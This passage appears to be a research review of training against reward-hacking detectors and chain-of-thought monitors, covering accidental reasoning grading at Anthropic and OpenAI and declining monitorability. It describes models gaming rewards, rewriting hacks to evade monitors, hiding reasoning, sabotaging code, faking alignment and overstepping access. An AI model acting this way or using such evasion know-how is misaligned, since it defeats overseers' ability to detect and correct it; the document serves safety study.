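The example is human compassion. People can feel bad because they believe that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond to beliefs. Byrnes thinks that the brain updates beliefs and desires separately, with prediction errors changing beliefs and rewards changing desires. A painful belief can therefore affect what people want without directly teaching them to hide the belief from their reward system. In a language model, the same weights produce both beliefs and desires, so a penalty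 on a "bad thought" can change how the model represents the thought.

Byrnes added a correction in February 2026. If the system already has two deceptive plans and only one triggers the alarm, rewards won't directly create the undetected plan, but they will make it more common if the system happens to try it. The same thing happens in GRPO when a hack escapes the detector. The design protects the information the detector reads, but it does not protect against plans the detector misjudges.

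The frozen copy in *Features as Rewards* has a similar strength and weakness. The reward can't change the copy's activations, but it can reinforce any text that the probe scores too highly. A closer imitation of the brain would apply the reward only to the weights responsible for desires. A commenter suggested gradient routing for this, which limits an update to chosen parts of a model, but it isn't clear that language models have separate parts for beliefs and desires. Byrnes doesn't consider the human version fully reliable either, because people often find ways around their own social instincts.

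### Several detectors and targeted retraining

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a synthesis published in April 2026, tentatively favors training on more detectors if they differ enough. A judge that reads the code might catch a disguise that fools a probe, and if every disguise is hard to learn, honest work may be the easiest way to satisfy all the detectors. The post still favors holding some detectors back, but its author thinks that training on all of them might be acceptable if they are diverse enough.

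An Anthropic experiment suggests that two detectors can be harder to evade than either one alone. It rewarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 for inserting hidden flaws into code without alerting a monitor. When the monitor saw only the code, the model used its reasoning to design subtler flaws. If the monitor also read the reasoning, the model used it to argue that the flaws were harmless. Reasoning no longer helped the model succeed when it had to pass both monitors. But because the experiment rewarded sabotage, it can't show that a model facing both detectors would choose honest work.

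The post also proposes an alternative to penalizing flagged rollouts. Developers would ask a language model to describe the misconduct at several levels of generality. They would then turn the descriptions into principles and train the policy to reason about and follow them. A penalty for editing one test may only teach the policy to avoid that edit, whereas a principle against faking success might also cover hacks that the detector misses. This depends on how well the training generalizes, and the post doesn't report an experiment comparing the two approaches.

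Commenters insisted on a held-out test, and one argued that anyone who gives it up should admit that the situation is desperate. The author replied that parents don't avoid teaching good behavior in some situations just to keep those situations as tests, but conceded that the analogy is imperfect. Parents can watch a child in many situations they never planned as lessons, which is close to having a held-out test.

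### Experiments that could settle parts of the dispute

Bayes' rule isn't in dispute, but how training changes the numbers in it is. Several of the disagreements are specific enough to test in an environment with an independent measure of hacking:

| Claim | Experiment | Result that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting with a detector is better than training on it | Give both methods the same detector and total compute | The selected policies hack less than the penalized ones |
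| Some probes remain useful after training on another | Train on one probe, then test others that use different layers, data and designs | The other probes still catch the policy's remaining hacks |
| Retraining a probe makes hacking unreadable | Vary how often the probe changes, then fit new linear and nonlinear probes | The new probes get worse as retraining becomes more frequent |
| Diverse detectors favor honesty | Compare similar and dissimilar sets with equal initial error rates and penalties | Policies trained on dissimilar sets hack less |
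| Targeted retraining generalizes better than a penalty | Apply both to the same flagged rollouts | Hacks that the detector misses become rarer only with targeted retraining |

Each comparison needs many runs, because identical settings can produce both honest and hacking policies. It takes about 20 to 25 runs of each arrangement to reliably distinguish one that works half the time from one that works a tenth of the time. At the $60 per run reported in *Steering RL Training*, 25 runs of each of four arrangements would cost about $6,000, so small-model versions of these experiments are affordable.

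Larger models could behave differently, and experiments can't settle who should bear the burden of proof. Schoen wants developers to show that a technique leaves a trustworthy held-out detector before they use it. Nanda was defending research into these techniques and did not claim that companies should already use them in frontier training, so the two disagree partly about how quickly companies would use a promising research result in a product.

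## Detectors and accidental penalties in frontier training runs, 2025 and 2026

Most controlled experiments with detectors use small models and a loophole the researchers already know about. The large developers train much more capable models on many kinds of task, and publish far less about how they do it. Their disclosures from 2026 show that Anthropic monitors its training runs for reward hacking but keeps the monitor's verdicts out of the reward, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI have accidentally let the reward depend on a model's reasoning. These accidents are the closest thing to a full-scale test of reasoning penalties.

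### How Anthropic uses its training monitor

Anthropic has reason to worry about reward hacks even when the hacks themselves do no harm. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers MacDiarmid and colleagues gave models some knowledge of reward hacks and trained them on real coding environments from Anthropic's own runs. The models learned to hack, and in other tests they also cooperated with malicious users, pretended to be better aligned than they were, and tried to sabotage code. Three remedies were effective: preventing the hacking, making safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the hack is acceptable.

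Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview reports that small changes to Anthropic's normal training have not readily produced coherent or subtle misalignment. The company puts limited weight on this finding because the study used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which are much less capable than Mythos Preview.

Before training, Anthropic checks its environments for possible hacks and for prompts that contradict the reward. These checks found many problems, but some faulty environments still reached training. During reinforcement learning, a monitor looks for hacks in the rollouts. Anthropic tested a key component of this monitor on realistic reward hacks. The component flagged about 90% of these hacks often enough that Anthropic would have rated them a severe issue.

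That figure is a share of the hacks tested, not of individual rollouts, so it isn't comparable with the recall of a detector in the reward. A monitor outside the reward can be useful even if it misses most instances of a hack. A penalty based on a monitor that flags only one instance in twenty would be a weak deterrent. But if the hack appears in 100 rollouts, the same monitor has a 99% chance of flagging at least one, and a developer who reads that rollout can fix the environment for all of them.

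The monitor's misses are more worrying, because a developer can fix only the problems it detects. It did not reliably flag models that did only the graded part of a task or stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. It also missed a hack that an inoculation prompt had described as permissible. Unless someone finds these hacks another way, they keep earning reward while the more obvious ones disappear.

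Anthropic also had Mythos Preview rewrite hacks that the monitor reliably caught, to make them harder to detect. A single rewrite lowered detection rates by 1% to 60%, but every hack stayed above the threshold for a severe issue. With up to 50 rewrites and access to the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold. Anthropic calls the second test unrealistically adversarial because the company doesn't train against this monitor. The test might be too mild for a developer who did, because a training run can sample many thousands of attempts, although each one would return only the monitor's score, not its reasoning.

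### What Anthropic penalizes

Anthropic's stated policy separates the detectors it learns from and the behavior it trains on:

| Signal | Stated use in training Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Monitors that read the chain of thought or activations | Not trained against, with two exceptions |
| Reinforcement learning monitor, alignment audits and monitoring after deployment | Not in the reward, but the findings can lead to repairs |
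| Certain kinds of misconduct in environments built to provoke them | Penalized directly |

One exception is that filters with access to the chain of thought selected some of the fine-tuning data taken from earlier models. The other is that reasoning was accidentally exposed to the reward.

When a monitor or an audit reveals a problem, Anthropic builds a simple test that reproduces it and uses that test to develop a remedy. The remedy's training data differs from both the test and the original monitor or audit, which Anthropic keeps for checking the final model. By Mowshowitz's standard this is still indirect pressure, since the findings influence the model. But it is much weaker than a penalty on every rollout, and it gives the policy no feedback on which wording got past the monitor.

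Anthropic added the direct penalties after its staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview and saw it take more access than it should have or destroy things to get around an obstacle. The new environments provoke such behavior and penalize it. In some of them, the misconduct has already happened when the model takes over, so that it can learn to disclose what went wrong.

These environments reward the model only for avoiding the misconduct, not for finishing the task. In the deterrence model, the incentive to misbehave is G − H, the task reward for a hack minus the task reward for an honest attempt. With no task reward, this difference is zero, so any penalty deters misconduct as long as the detector flags it more often than honest behavior. Covert misconduct earns the model no more than avoiding it does.

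This arrangement can't teach a model to do the task, since doing nothing gets the same reward as doing it well. It also relies on restraint carrying over to environments that reward finishing the task. Anthropic deliberately made the new environments unlike its evaluations and the internal settings where the trouble had appeared, so any later improvement in those evaluations and settings would be evidence that restraint carries over.

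### Reasoning that Anthropic's reward could see

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes were confined to computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering environments. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

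Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, lists two earlier incidents in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Anthropic exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning to oversight during training, apparently because it hadn't decided whether to avoid this. A separate technical error later exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training.

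The 8% is an upper limit on how often the error changed a reward, because exposing the reasoning to a grader did not necessarily affect the score. Code that only runs a program's tests, for example, may give the same reward whatever the model wrote beforehand. In some of the affected episodes, however, a preference model (a kind of reward model) scored text that included the reasoning. It could have given higher scores to reasoning that looked helpful or harmless, even without instructions to check for bad intentions. The 8% also doesn't show whether the error raised or lowered rewards.

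Anthropic doesn't know whether the error changed the model's reasoning much, but considers it plausible that it had some effect. Several of its tests bear on this:

| Test of Mythos Preview | Result | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the reasoning with a paraphrase and let the model finish a math problem | No loss of performance | Things the model never writes down |
| SHADE-Arena, in which the model pursues a secret side task while a monitor watches | On transcripts with long reasoning, success without detection rose from about 0% to about 3.8% | Secrets that are not in the prompt |
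| Minimal-LinuxBench, an internal test of the same kind | Slightly above or below Claude Opus, depending on the setting | Secrets that are not in the prompt |

The paraphrase test is evidence against a private code, since a code that depended on exact wording would not survive paraphrasing. The rise on SHADE-Arena suggests somewhat better control over what the reasoning contains. But Mythos Preview is also more capable than earlier models, and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had trained with the same error, so comparing the two models can't separate the effect of the exposure from the effects of other changes.

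A better comparison might be between kinds of task within a single model, because the error affected only some of them. If the exposure had taught the model to control its reasoning, it would more likely show better control in the affected kinds of task than in software engineering. A reader of Redwood's post wondered whether the reverse is true. This comparison would still miss any effect that had spread to every task, and the small-model experiments of Mitrani and colleagues show that concealment can spread.

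Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model's written reasoning fully describes how it reasons. But it argues that if a subject doesn't appear legibly in that text, the model probably isn't using the text to reason about it step by step. The model would have to do that thinking internally, which limits how sophisticated it can be. A subject's absence from the text is therefore better evidence against complicated misconduct than against hacks as simple as those in OpenAI's experiment with penalizing flagged reasoning.

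### How an audit could have found the error

Redwood thought that an inspector could have found the larger error by reading 100 random inputs to the reward function, provided that the inspector knew what to look for. The arithmetic supports this. If a share q of the episodes expose the reasoning, the chance of finding at least one of them in 100 is

1 − (1 − q)¹⁰⁰

The chance that random reading finds the error is more than 99.9% for q = 8%, but only about 1% for q = 0.01%, the upper limit for the earlier error in Opus 4.6. Redwood suggests looking more closely at the most influential parts of training, such as the end.

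In a second check, which doesn't require anyone to read the inputs, the developer takes stored rollouts, changes only the reasoning, and recalculates the reward. If the reward changes by more than its normal random variation, some part of it depends on the reasoning. Redwood, which could not observe work inside the company, guessed that noticing the error in the 4.6 models should have taken a few hours, and that a process to catch most faulty environments before training would have taken one person a couple of weeks.

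Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood doubts that the accidents are the main reason for any loss of openness. Greenblatt guesses that Claude models write out considerably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, largely because they don't distinguish strongly between their reasoning and their output. This would be a form of feedback spillover. If the guess is right, fixing the faulty environments would leave most of the pressure in place.

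### OpenAI's accidental grading

Redwood's post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. OpenAI then built a system that automatically detects training on the chain of thought, ran it on past training runs, and found that some had been affected too.

In May 2026, OpenAI reported that it had accidentally graded some models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning. It had first shown a draft of the report to Redwood, which published *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The graders were LLM judges whose scores counted towards the reward, and some of them could see the reasoning. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the rollouts.

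OpenAI looked for damage in several ways, first checking whether access to the reasoning had changed the grades. Graders with and without access agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. Any effect on the rewards was therefore too small for this method to detect.

It then followed a monitorability score through the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant. The score comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, and combines two measures of how often a monitor that reads the reasoning is right:

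score = true positive rate × true negative rate

The score is recall multiplied by the true negative rate, which is the share of innocent cases that the monitor does not flag. With 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero. The tests behind the score check whether the reasoning reveals the steps needed to solve a problem, a property of the final answer, or an outside influence such as a planted hint.

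OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score. Of all the incidents, this is the closest to a controlled experiment, because the comparison model differs mainly in the factor under study. OpenAI did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI also deliberately graded reasoning in experiments to find out how much grading causes obfuscation. All but one of the experiments used more affected samples than any released model had, and various properties of the reasoning did not change at the amounts tested. OpenAI concluded that the accidental grading was unlikely to have had a substantial effect.

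### How small an effect the tests could miss

Redwood mostly agreed, and its reviewer judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have added about releasing these models. The remaining doubt is about effects too small or too specialized for the tests to detect.

The comparison of graders has limited precision. Redwood suggests that two graders with slightly different prompts might disagree 3% of the time even if neither sees the reasoning. A further 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning would then be hard to notice. In a large run, that could still be a lot of training. Redwood guesses at a total of ten trillion tokens for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which gives:

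| Share of affected trajectories in which the reasoning changes the grade | Share of all trajectories | Tokens of training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015% | 1.5 billion |
| 0.1% | 0.0015% | 150 million |

(The review also gives 0.015% for the lower case, which looks like a mistake.) For comparison, Wong and colleagues' coding policies produced about 100,000 rollouts per run, or about 100 million tokens at an assumed 1,000 tokens per rollout. That was enough for many of the policies to learn to evade a detector.

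The comparison exaggerates the danger in one respect, because Wong and colleagues' penalty was large, pushed consistently against hacking, and applied to a single kind of task, while an occasional change in a grader's score may push in no consistent direction. Redwood assumes that a weak effect spread over many rollouts does about as much as a strong effect on proportionally fewer. It knows of no strong evidence against this assumption, but the small-model experiments haven't tested it.

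An average score can also miss the loss of a rare behavior. Suppose the model admitted to a misaligned goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories and the grader penalized every admission. The model might stop making these admissions and otherwise reason as before. A monitor would still detect planted hints just as well, so the monitorability score would not change, but OpenAI would have lost evidence that the model had such goals.

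OpenAI's staff told Redwood that they thought this scenario unlikely, but couldn't share their reasons. They may have read enough transcripts to know. Redwood put the chance that the accident suppressed admissions of power-seeking goals or similar at perhaps 3%. It also thought that a model that had learned not to mention its goals would probably still reveal a damaging action in its reasoning. So the risk is more to a developer's understanding of the model's goals than to its ability to detect damaging actions.

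The deliberate experiments reduce uncertainty about the properties they measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. Rare admissions might disappear faster or slower than those properties change. Redwood suggested repeating the experiments with properties closer to the ones people worry about.

Readers' trust in OpenAI also affects how convincing this evidence is. Redwood's reviewer wrote that it would not persuade someone who assumed OpenAI had selected it to reassure readers. The scale of the training, which matters most for judging a weak effect, is commercially sensitive. However, OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing.

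Both companies' accidents may also affect later models. Developers sometimes fine-tune a new model on transcripts from older ones, so the new model can inherit reasoning that training has already made less open. Anthropic traces a weak incentive of this kind in Mythos Preview back several generations, to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

### Whether models can control or leave out their reasoning

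Penalties are only one threat to a monitor that reads reasoning. A model might also be able to solve the task without writing anything useful, which researchers call no-CoT capability, or to keep a particular subject out of the text, which they call controllability.

In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at following instructions about what their reasoning should contain. Larger models did somewhat better, but control decreased with more post-training and longer thinking. These early results were reassuring, because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't easily do so to evade a monitor.

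By the autumn the results were less uniform. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, collected what three developers had published up to the middle of October:

| Model | Control over its reasoning | Other changes the developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Substantially higher than in GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 Thinking | Substantially harder to monitor, and can do many more tasks without written reasoning |
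| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Slightly higher than in Mythos Preview, with the best prompt | Anthropic has also raised concerns about the monitorability of its Mythos models |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | No higher than in Gemini 3.1 Pro, allowing for the length of the reasoning | Harder to monitor than past models, but still legible and free of spontaneous obfuscation |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because each developer uses its own tests and definitions.

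Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI then looked for the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They found that models can do more without written reasoning when the base model predicts text better, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

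Wang and colleagues claim only that reinforcement learning can increase control, while the March result was that more post-training reduced it. These may both be true of different models and methods, since post-training covers many kinds of training. The reinforcement learning finding does mean that a developer can't rely on further training to make reasoning less controllable.

The link with text prediction is harder to avoid, because pretraining aims to make models predict text well. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of this link and argues that every frontier developer should publish how its models' unwritten reasoning improves as perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, improves.

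Controllability is a less certain warning sign. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relation between control and monitorability depended on the kind of control and the monitoring test used. A model may be able to leave something out of its reasoning when asked, but still include it otherwise.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, found a similar decline across developers. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Recent models solve harder problems without written reasoning, are better at leaving things out of their written reasoning when told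 to, and more often get past a monitor that sees only their actions.

Models still have trouble keeping something out of their reasoning when the reasoning is very long, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings. The institute considers monitoring useful, especially against misconduct that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. The tests of omission used explicit instructions, so they measure whether models can omit something, not how often they do so in ordinary use.

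These trends may make hacks with silent reasoning common enough for training with a penalty to reinforce them. Suppose a penalty applies to any hack whose reasoning mentions the plan, and all 16 rollouts in a GRPO group are hacks. If one hack in 1,000 has silent reasoning, only 1.6% of groups contain an example for training to reinforce. If one in ten does, 81% of groups contain one. The same accidental penalty could therefore do more damage to a newer model that can already hack without writing about it. OpenAI's tests of the GPT-5.4 models were reassuring, but a similar accident could affect GPT-6 Astra differently.

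### What developers promise and disclose

Wang and colleagues call monitorability a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases and note that the company has so far relied partly on the chain of thought. In 2025, OpenAI advised against strong optimization pressure on reasoning. It had no way then to check its own training runs for violations, but the system that found the accidental grading now lets it do so.

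A monitor that developers keep out of training can catch misbehavior only if it is running. Davies and Bearman recount that after OpenAI's agents took unauthorized actions in what became known as the Hugging Face incident, the company concluded that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

The industry has agreed on the general aim more than on the measurements. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommends that its industry publish standardized tests of monitorability in *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), and warns that development choices could easily destroy the ability to monitor reasoning. Davies and Bearman propose five things to report:

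- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and the relevant details of the model's architecture
- how readable the reasoning is
- how faithfully it reflects what the model computes
- what share of harmful behavior gets past the monitor
- how much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with the actions alone

At least one of the three developers has reported on each item, but none has reported on all of them. The last item would be particularly useful after an accidental exposure. If reading the reasoning helps a monitor less and less, the developer has lost oversight, whether the cause was a penalty, spillover or a better base model.

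Davies and Bearman hope disclosure will make it embarrassing for companies to let monitorability decline. The first large test was discouraging, because OpenAI reported that monitorability had declined in GPT-6 Astra, drew heavy criticism, and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman also want evaluators working inside the companies, or an independent verification body, to repeat the audit with deeper access. Google DeepMind has said it may share raw reasoning where a specific safety question justifies it. Anthropic says it would generally try to share architectural information that is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but that such information carries a high risk of leaking.
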